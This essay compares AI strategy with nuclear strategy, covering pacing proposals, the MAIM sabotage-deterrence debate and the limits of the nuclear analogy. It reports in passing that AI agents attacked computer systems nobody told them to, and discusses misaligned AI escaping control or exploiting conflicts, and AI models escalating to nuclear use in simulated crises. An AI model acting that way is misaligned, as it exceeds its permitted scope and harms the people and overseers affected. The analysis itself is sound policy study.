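| Cooperative development | National and international rules keep careful developers in the lead | Powerful AI arrives before the rules |
| National advantage | The United States and its allies build aligned AI first | Alignment is hard, or rivals speed up in response |
| Moratorium | Governments stop development above a set level of capability | A major state or company refuses to stop |
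| Pacing | Companies slow down so that safety work can keep up | Safety work takes longer than rivals will wait |
| Resilience | Institutions adapt to AI and defend against its misuse | AI improves faster than institutions can adapt |

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, became the best-known advocate of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind that September. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

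In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed legislation requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, which wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. The project's modelling suggests that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

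Much of this dispute is about how long safety work will take. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies might be able to slow down for an extra nine months of safety work without losing that lead, but if the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, they can't keep it unless China slows down too.

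Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, worry less about the speed of AI itself. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on people and organisations. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on resilience as well as on alignment.

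### Concepts, models, evidence and policy

AI strategists now share many concepts. Lifland can dispute Amodei's plan in detail because both mean much the same thing by alignment, pacing and recursive self-improvement. The terms for AI itself are less consistent. Maas's review lists twelve names for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "superintelligence", and some of them describe different things. Amodei complains that people treat recursive self-improvement as all or nothing, when it ranges from writing routine code to building a successor without human help.

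The models rest on very little data. In one of the few direct tests, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

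Players were no more cautious when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. This supports the basic idea of the racing models only weakly, because Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the players risked only their own winnings, not a catastrophe for everyone.

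Events have tested some empirical claims. In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether developers could reach advanced AI mainly by scaling up existing methods. Progress since then strongly supports the view that these methods would go far. The attacks by OpenAI's agents showed that capable systems can pursue harmful aims that nobody gave them, as Bostrom and others had warned. But the attacks did little damage, so they don't show how likely a permanent loss of control is.

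How far AI can automate AI research is still in dispute. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on such research and on tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been fast. No one has yet shown whether a company's rivals will slow down when it does.

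Policy is the least settled part of AI strategy, though people who disagree about strategy often support the same first steps. Lifland, for example, backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, government testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, but also wants a pause, which Amodei opposes.

### Converging or changing direction?

The best evidence for convergence comes from 2025. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. By November the two groups had found much to agree on. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) accepted that alignment was unsolved and supported transparency, independent audits and safeguards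 against unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI companies, supported Amodei's call for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits.

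The argument that the field keeps changing direction relies on some of the same people. In 2017 many in the field thought it was too early to recommend policies. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause, which Amodei still thinks "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about safety. By November 2026 he wanted speed limits, though earlier that year he had argued that governments should start with transparency laws, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

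These changes look more like responses to new evidence than like fashion, since Amodei named the events that changed his mind. This also means the present agreement could be fragile. The companies agree more about audits than about how fast to develop AI. Gan points out that the Accord sets no limit on speed, and in his model it doesn't slow the race.

### When does the clock start?

Whether AI strategy is behind or ahead of nuclear strategy depends on which starting point is used for the comparison. The table treats each starting point as the equivalent of 1945 and counts forward to 2026.

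| Year | What happened in AI strategy | If this matches 1945, 2026 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good writes about machines that design better machines | 2006 |
| 2008 | Omohundro describes goals that many AI systems would share | 1963 |
| 2013 | Armstrong and colleagues publish the racing model | 1958 |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | 1957 |
| 2018 | Dafoe publishes his research agenda | 1953 |
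| 2023 | An open letter makes a pause a public issue | 1948 |

If AI strategy began in 2014, it is now as old as nuclear strategy was two years before Wohlstetter's article on the balance of terror, so its lack of settled theory is unremarkable. If it began in 2008, it is as old as nuclear strategy was a year after the nuclear slowdown began. Counting from 1965 makes AI strategy look far slower than it was, because the field hardly existed then.

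The starting date also affects whether the field seems to have already had its burst of ideas. If the period starts in 2008, Omohundro's idea that AIs would share certain goals, the racing model and Bostrom's book all appeared within six years, and much of the later work looks like refinement. A 2014 start makes most of those ideas precursors and gives more weight to the newer work on pacing and resilience, though nobody can yet say which recent ideas later writers will have to use.

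All these dates mark ideas or public debates, whereas 1945 marks the first use of nuclear weapons. If the counterpart to Hiroshima is the first superintelligence, the period comparable to the years after 1945 has not yet begun.

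## What happened when deterrence theory was applied to superintelligence?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). It is probably the most direct attempt yet to apply nuclear concepts to AI.

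### The argument for MAIM

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might build weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The danger comes from the gap between rivals rather than the level either has reached. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI takes over AI research completely and makes it ten times faster. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader will make five years of progress at the old pace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls this stage an "intelligence recursion".

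A promise not to use the advantage would be worth little, because nobody could punish the leader for breaking it. The leader might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the leader to keep control.

Their threats could start with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out these threats, because leading projects need huge data centres that are hard to bury, most AI companies have poor security, and few suppliers can make the best chips. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. On this view, some deterrence already exists, even if no government has announced it.

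*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposed ways to make deterrence more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how their response would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them against attack, and agree on inspections so that nobody had to rely on spying alone.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

| Part of MAIM | Nuclear counterpart | Where the match fails |
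|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's lead | Fear of a disarming first strike | A lead grows gradually, while a strike is a single event |
| Threat of sabotage | Threat of retaliation | Sabotage has to come before the harm, not after it |
| Exposed data centres | Cities without missile defences | A data centre is part of the threat, and a city is not |
| Steps from covert to open attack | Kahn's ladder | The main purpose is to stop a project, not to win a dispute |
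| Inspections | Inspections under arms control treaties | Counting chips reveals less than counting missiles |

The second row matters most. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. In nuclear strategy, MAIM is therefore closest to a counterforce strike. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

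A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why the authors chose preemption. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, victory has to be worth more than about 122 when π is 90 per cent, and more than 9,100 when π is 10 per cent. A secure second strike deters by keeping π low. The model assumes that a state that loses the race could not retaliate, so any threat has to take effect before the winner reaches superintelligence.

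The third row shows the effect on stability. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but destroying a city does not protect the attacker. MAIM would leave the threatening project exposed, which is closer to the position of the American bombers whose vulnerability worried Wohlstetter in the 1950s. In a crisis, the other side would have a reason to attack such a target early, because destroying it would reduce the threat.

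The threatened penalty may also be too small to deter a state. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's first commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. The state may therefore decide to proceed despite the threat.

In Snyder's terms, sabotage is deterrence by denial. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to a government and the attempt to build it would cost 50. If sabotage only destroys the project, it needs more than a 95 per cent chance of success to deter the attempt. If successful sabotage also brought wider hostilities and a further loss of 1,000, a chance of about 48 per cent would be enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of advanced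 AI, likewise concludes that MAIM would probably need threats of punishment to work, and that those are the threats most likely to lead to war. Abecassis adds that cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk of failure than this kind of calculation implies.

### Could rivals see the danger coming?

A government can't stop a project in time unless it knows how advanced the project is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware. His example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum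 and Dung, 2026) adds that if rivals can't measure each other's AI, both may enter a war expecting to win.

False alarms would be common if real bids for superintelligence were rare. If 50 of 1,000 large computing projects were real bids, an intelligence agency that recognised 90 per cent of them and mistook 10 per cent of the other 950 for bids would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage gives a government more reason to act on a false alarm. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state without inspectors may not know when to carry out the threat meant to secure inspections.

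### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, ask which step China should treat as intolerable if the United States never takes a large one.

Hendrycks drew the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thought this far too late, because recursive self-improvement might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years under most projections. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

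The power grid is weak evidence, because there may have been no planned attack to deter. A national blackout would also be obvious to everyone, wherever the exact line was. Automated research comes in degrees, with no equally obvious moment, so two governments could honestly disagree about when a company had crossed the line.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Abecassis doubted that it would. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he had taken part in, where players act as governments, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides' projects slowed, but he had never seen one stop. These games are limited evidence, since their results depend on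 what the players and organisers already believe about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim than the original paper's. That paper described a world in which no power would dare to try for a monopoly, while the reply also defends MAIM in the case where one tries and is only slowed down.

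Developers could also make sabotage harder by spreading their computing over many sites or hiding it underground. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states which valued mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralised. They might, but each government would have to leave its most valuable projects open to attack by its main rival.

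Protecting AI projects could also make the remaining threats more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Each government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

### Would it start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney think a state might not dare to carry out the threat. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and misread what it saw. Arnold describes a spiral much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with sabotage in place of a nuclear strike.

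A rough calculation shows how a government might decide. Suppose it counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 200, and thinks each month of delay lowers the chance of domination by 2 percentage points. A month of delay is then worth 2. The government has three options, and all the figures are invented:

| Attack | Delay gained | Chance the victim detects who did it | Chance of war if detected | Value of the delay | Expected loss from war |
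|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 2 months | 30% | 2% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Large cyberattack | 6 months | 70% | 10% | 12 | 14 |
| Missile strikes | 18 months | 100% | 40% | 36 | 80 |

Only the covert attack is worthwhile, and it gains very little time. This is much like what the players did in Abecassis's exercises.

The large cyberattack is a close call. It becomes worthwhile if the delay rises from six months to eight, or if the chance of detection falls from 70 to 50 per cent. But the chance of war after detection affects the decision more, because reasonable estimates of it vary so much. Even if detection were certain, the expected loss would rise only from 14 to 20. An adviser who puts the chance of war after detection at 2 per cent would calculate an expected loss of 2.8, while one who puts it at 40 per cent would calculate 56.

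The government's fear of its rival matters even more. If its leaders thought the rival was almost certain to dominate them, and that each month of delay would lower that chance by 5 percentage points, even the missile strikes would be worthwhile, with a gain of 90 against an expected loss of 80. Wohlstetter worried about this kind of desperation, and Hendrycks's suggested red line comes just when a rival would feel most desperate.

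Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act and sabotage a form of self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney object that governments see training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms can change, but Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of preemption is Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it is weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond.

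### How likely is it, and compared with what?

After this first round of argument, Oscar Delaney separated two questions that the original paper had run together. One is whether threats of sabotage will in fact slow AI down, and the other is whether anyone should want them to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the first into three claims and gives his confidence in each:

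| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to small changes, since 80 per cent for each claim would give 51 per cent. It may also be a little low as an estimate of deterrence, because the second claim requires actual attacks and so excludes a threat that persuaded Washington to hold back without one.

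Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because even an early superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence. If China kept a few dozen warheads that it could launch, American AI would be much less frightening and China would have less reason to attack. So MAIM works best if nuclear deterrence is about to fail.

The answer to the second question depends on what else might happen. Someone who thinks that nobody can align superintelligence without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks alignment is manageable and nuclear war would be ruinous would not. The first would advise keeping data centres isolated and easy to disable, while the second would advise hardening them and threatening to punish attackers. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification and alignment.

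*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares MAIM with other possible futures. Its four scenarios are an international halt, a national project in which the United States races for control, light regulation of private companies, and a "threat of sabotage" modelled on MAIM. The team rated the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
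|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, but readers who think a halt is unrealistic can still use the other three rows. The threat of sabotage is rated no worse than a national project in any column and better in two. Choosing it over light regulation means accepting more risk of war in exchange for less risk of misuse and loss of control.

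The team thinks the threat of sabotage could be stable only if rivals can detect and disrupt each other's projects within the "breakout time" a project needs to secretly exceed the permitted level. If breakout takes six months, a rival that needs two months to notice and three to act will be in time. If automated research cuts breakout time to two months, the same rival will be three months late. Governments could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, though by then they would be close to an agreed halt.

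Security also has to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let a rival government in. The team asks whether sabotage can be repeated, since each attack may use up a method and teach the victim to defend against it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the regime will hold for some years, until states can move to inspections they trust.

### Protecting AI projects instead

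Critics who reject MAIM have proposed several alternatives. Abecassis would keep the threats but apply them much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed replacing MAIM's threats with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its society and data centres harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive over many steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment justifies a war. He also reports that neither government seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms so far, which counts against the view that MAIM already describes how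 they behave. But a promise between rivals who distrust each other may not last if progress is much faster than he expects.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) also starts from resilience. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Nuclear planners say that a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient in a similar way, and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave decision-makers with as many options as possible. They do not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

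MAIM is based on the Cold War idea that mutual vulnerability can restrain both sides, while the rideout strategy follows Wohlstetter's advice to protect the forces an enemy would most like to destroy. The two are hard to combine because a rival can't threaten to disable a data centre that can ride out an attack.

Which lesson is better depends on the main danger. If it is that fear of a rival leads to war, protecting AI projects should help, as protecting bombers did. If it is that a developer loses control of its AI, protection does not prevent that and removes one possible way to stop the project. Nuclear strategists did not face this choice, because putting a missile in a hardened silo does not make it harder for its owner to control.

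Other researchers hope that the shared danger will make threats less necessary. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) uses a series of game-theory models and finds that risks such as misuse and misalignment could give rivals reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race, because China does not yet seem determined to join one. If they are right about China, threatening its projects now could help create the rivalry that MAIM is supposed to manage.

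### A faster argument than the nuclear one

Researchers at RAND, MIRI and IAPS had published detailed objections to MAIM by the end of April 2025, within two months of the proposal. A defence of MAIM followed in September, and RAND's rideout strategy appeared about 13 months after the original paper. Early nuclear ideas usually took longer to attract detailed criticism. Eight years passed between Brodie's call for guaranteed retaliation and RAND's report on bomber bases, although Kaufmann answered massive retaliation in the same year that Dulles announced it.

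Some of the difference is due to publishing, since a blog post takes days and the bomber study took years of research. MAIM's critics also had an existing theory to use, whereas Kaufmann and Wohlstetter had to develop many of their tests as they went. Abecassis tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence that he drew partly from earlier work by Mazarr, and Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made MAD work.

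The proposal changed under criticism. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the parallel with MAD as a teaching device and said their case relied on the particular features of AI. They gave more weight to vague red lines, gradual escalation and the benefits of merely slowing a rival down. These changes made MAIM easier to defend but also made it harder to say what would count as failure.

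The debate has moved quickly but produced few new concepts. Denial, escalation ladders and the second strike all date from the golden age, and governments already used breakout time to judge Iran's nuclear programme. The main new idea is MAIM, a balance in which each side deters the other by keeping the ability to disable the other's most important project. It may become a core idea, since so many writers have already argued with it. But it has much less evidence behind it than the nuclear ideas had at a similar age. Kaufmann could judge massive retaliation by how Washington had acted in recent wars, while MAIM's critics have had to rely on tabletop games and attacks on Iran.

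## Which differences between nuclear weapons and AI limit the comparison?

MAIM is one of many attempts to apply nuclear history to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 of them, including the original MAIM paper. She searched academic databases and the wider web for works in English, and kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear experience. She left out works that said little about any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only wanted existing agreements to cover particular uses of AI. The rest fell into four problem areas:

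| Problem area | What researchers draw on | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so AI developers should not rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races and limits on the spread of weapons | Governments could control advanced chips much as they control uranium |
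| International institutions and agreements | Arms control treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An IAEA for AI would struggle, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material |
| Safety regulation within a country | The regulation of nuclear power | Developers should show in advance that risks are below a set level |

Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear analogy don't require close similarity, in reply to critics who often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. The analogy can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is a useful warning for anyone designing an AI treaty,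 even though chips are very different from uranium. The comparison is also useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Shared concepts also save time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says no historical analogy fully fits AI, but it relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

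Hatz makes a good case, although her selection favours it. People who think the analogy is useless rarely write papers drawing lessons from it, so few of them could appear among the 43. Her argument is also about making policy, where even a comparison that fails can be instructive. Using the comparison to predict a plateau requires the causes of the nuclear plateau to be present in AI strategy too. The most likely causes were that strategists had worked out most of the implications of the weapons of 1960, and that RAND and the universities had changed. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters here only if it affects one of those causes.

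### A technology that keeps changing

AI has not stabilized as nuclear weapons had by about 1960. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers trained the largest models with more than ten billion times the computing power used for the largest models of 2010.

They also describe what might happen if AI sped up other sciences. If it made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the field would have reached the point otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

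The tenfold figure is only an illustration. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and expert opinion varied widely. The head of Microsoft wanted to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, so researchers would keep those theories for longer.

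If nuclear strategy produced fewer new ideas partly because the weapons stopped changing, AI's rapid change is a good reason to expect AI strategy to stay productive. The main evidence against this is cyber strategy, whose theorists produced few core ideas of their own even though the technology kept changing.

Rapid change can also stop new ideas from lasting. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that no advantage in technological competition lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. An idea that depends on a particular advantage may go out of date just as quickly. Hatz similarly suggests that the most relevant nuclear analogy might change faster than researchers can study it. Ideas that go out of date within two years would hardly count as core ideas, so a field could produce many of them and still be on a plateau.

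### More players, and some of them companies

Most golden age models had two players, both governments. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two simultaneous AI races, one between the United States and China and one among about five companies. Those seven players form 21 pairs, and some of their relationships have no nuclear counterpart. For instance, a company may sell its AI to the same government that is deciding how to regulate it. Arguments about MAIM mostly leave out these relationships. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but notes that many independent companies make key decisions there.

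The number of players in AI seems less important than the fact that some of them are companies. More players should create more problems for theorists to work on, but the second nuclear age also added players, and strategists produced only about four core ideas in three decades.

Governments paid for nuclear weapons and decided what to do with them. By contrast, American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, according to Pruet and colleagues, while the Pentagon's budget for all research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Company heads also make decisions about AI that a president would make about nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares their power to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Unlike a launch, a release would not kill people within half an hour, but millions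 could eventually suffer if others misuse the model. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary, as *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) points out.

Nuclear strategists never had to work out when to release a dangerous but useful product to the public, so this question might lead to new ideas. But private development could deprive outside researchers of the facts they need. RAND's analysts could work out the importance of lighter hydrogen bombs because the government let some of them see secret data. Pruet and colleagues think security experts need similar help from AI companies today. If the companies treat what they know as a trade secret, strategists may spend their time analysing last year's models.

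This difference may not last either. President Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War, and the Modern War Institute suggests that the United States could use emergency powers to make AI companies support the military in a war with China.

### One technology, many uses

Nuclear technology has one use that dominates international politics. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in nearly every part of the economy. AI is also harder to contain. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) considers how fast AI can spread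 the key difference from nuclear technology, since anyone can cheaply copy a trained model once its developer releases it.

Because AI has so many uses, its strategists have a much wider range of problems to study than nuclear strategists had, and those problems may emerge over a longer period. Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. If AI spreads as slowly, new problems could keep emerging long after the technology matures.

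But having a narrow subject may have helped nuclear strategy in its golden age. Baldwin disliked how narrow the subject became after 1955, yet strategists had most of their core ideas in those years. They all worked on the same problem, so a good answer from one mattered to the rest. In AI, an economist might have an excellent idea about wages and a lawyer one about liability, and neither would affect how anyone thinks about a race with China. So AI strategy as a whole may keep growing while producing no more new ideas about its central questions than nuclear strategy did after 1965.

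### What rivals can see

After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Even then, some senior officials in Washington didn't believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Modern War Institute expects no comparable signal when someone first builds superintelligence, and people may take some time to agree that it has happened. Poor visibility was already one of the main objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Pruet and colleagues add that AI might make important military discoveries inside a single data centre, where rivals could see almost nothing from outside.

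AI may also have no clear threshold comparable to acquiring a nuclear weapon. According to AI Frontiers, a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb makes an enormous difference, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception. The nuclear threshold is not perfectly sharp either, since the ability to build a bomb can give a country influence before it has one, an effect known as latent deterrence.

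Pruet and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve as developers spend more on it: gradually, abruptly, or in a "spiky" pattern, with extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as hacking. The pattern affects whether a state that is behind has a reason to attack. Suppose the state would lose 30 by bombing its rival's data centres. If AI improves gradually and the state would lose only 5 by letting the rival stay ahead, it should wait. If an abrupt improvement would let the rival dominate it, a loss of 100, attacking looks better. Spiky AI could favour either waiting or attacking, depending on whether it threatened something vital, such as hidden submarines.

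Small improvements in AI can also have sudden effects. If a military plan looks good for nine moves but leads to disaster on the tenth, an AI that can plan nine moves ahead will fall into the trap, while one that can plan ten will avoid it. A government whose AI gained that extra move could set traps that its rival couldn't see.

If AI improves gradually, there may never be a shock like Hiroshima that makes so many able people drop their other work to study strategy. An abrupt improvement would probably end any plateau in AI strategy, if people still had time to develop theories about it.

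### A weapon with aims of its own

Golden age strategists worried about losing control through human or machine error, such as an officer firing without orders or a radar identifying geese as bombers. The Modern War Institute observes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The rowing boat in Schelling's example might tip over but had nothing to gain from it, whereas a misaligned AI could benefit from a conflict between the governments trying to use it.

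This creates strategic problems with no Cold War equivalent. For example, a government might feed false data to a rival's AI to confuse it, and in doing so damage the safeguards that keep it under control, which could endanger both countries. The Modern War Institute suggests that nuclear powers might therefore eventually agree, openly or tacitly, not to interfere with some systems.

Ferguson borrows a different comparison from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who likens people living with superintelligence to horses. The number of horses in the world grew from less than half a million to more than 100 million while people needed them for work. After tractors and cars arrived, the number on American farms fell by 92 per cent between its peak and 1974. Deterrence theory is about how to influence a rival who has something to lose, and it is of little use to a weaker party that the stronger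 one no longer needs.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could have its own aims. This is probably the best reason to expect AI macrostrategy to have core ideas that don't come from nuclear strategy. However, Good, Omohundro and Bostrom had published several of the most important ideas about AI's aims by 2014. Researchers may have already found the main ones, as nuclear strategists seem to have done in their own field by the early 1960s.

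### Evidence every month

Nuclear strategists have never had a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed opponents to learn from, whereas AI strategists can run experiments, study accidents, and draw on new evidence every month.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI models faced each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. In open-ended games they always stopped short of general nuclear war, but under a deadline some of them escalated to it.

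This is useful evidence for a government considering asking such models for advice in a crisis, but much weaker evidence of how human leaders would behave. The paper suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If so, the experiment partly reproduces the strategists' own ideas.

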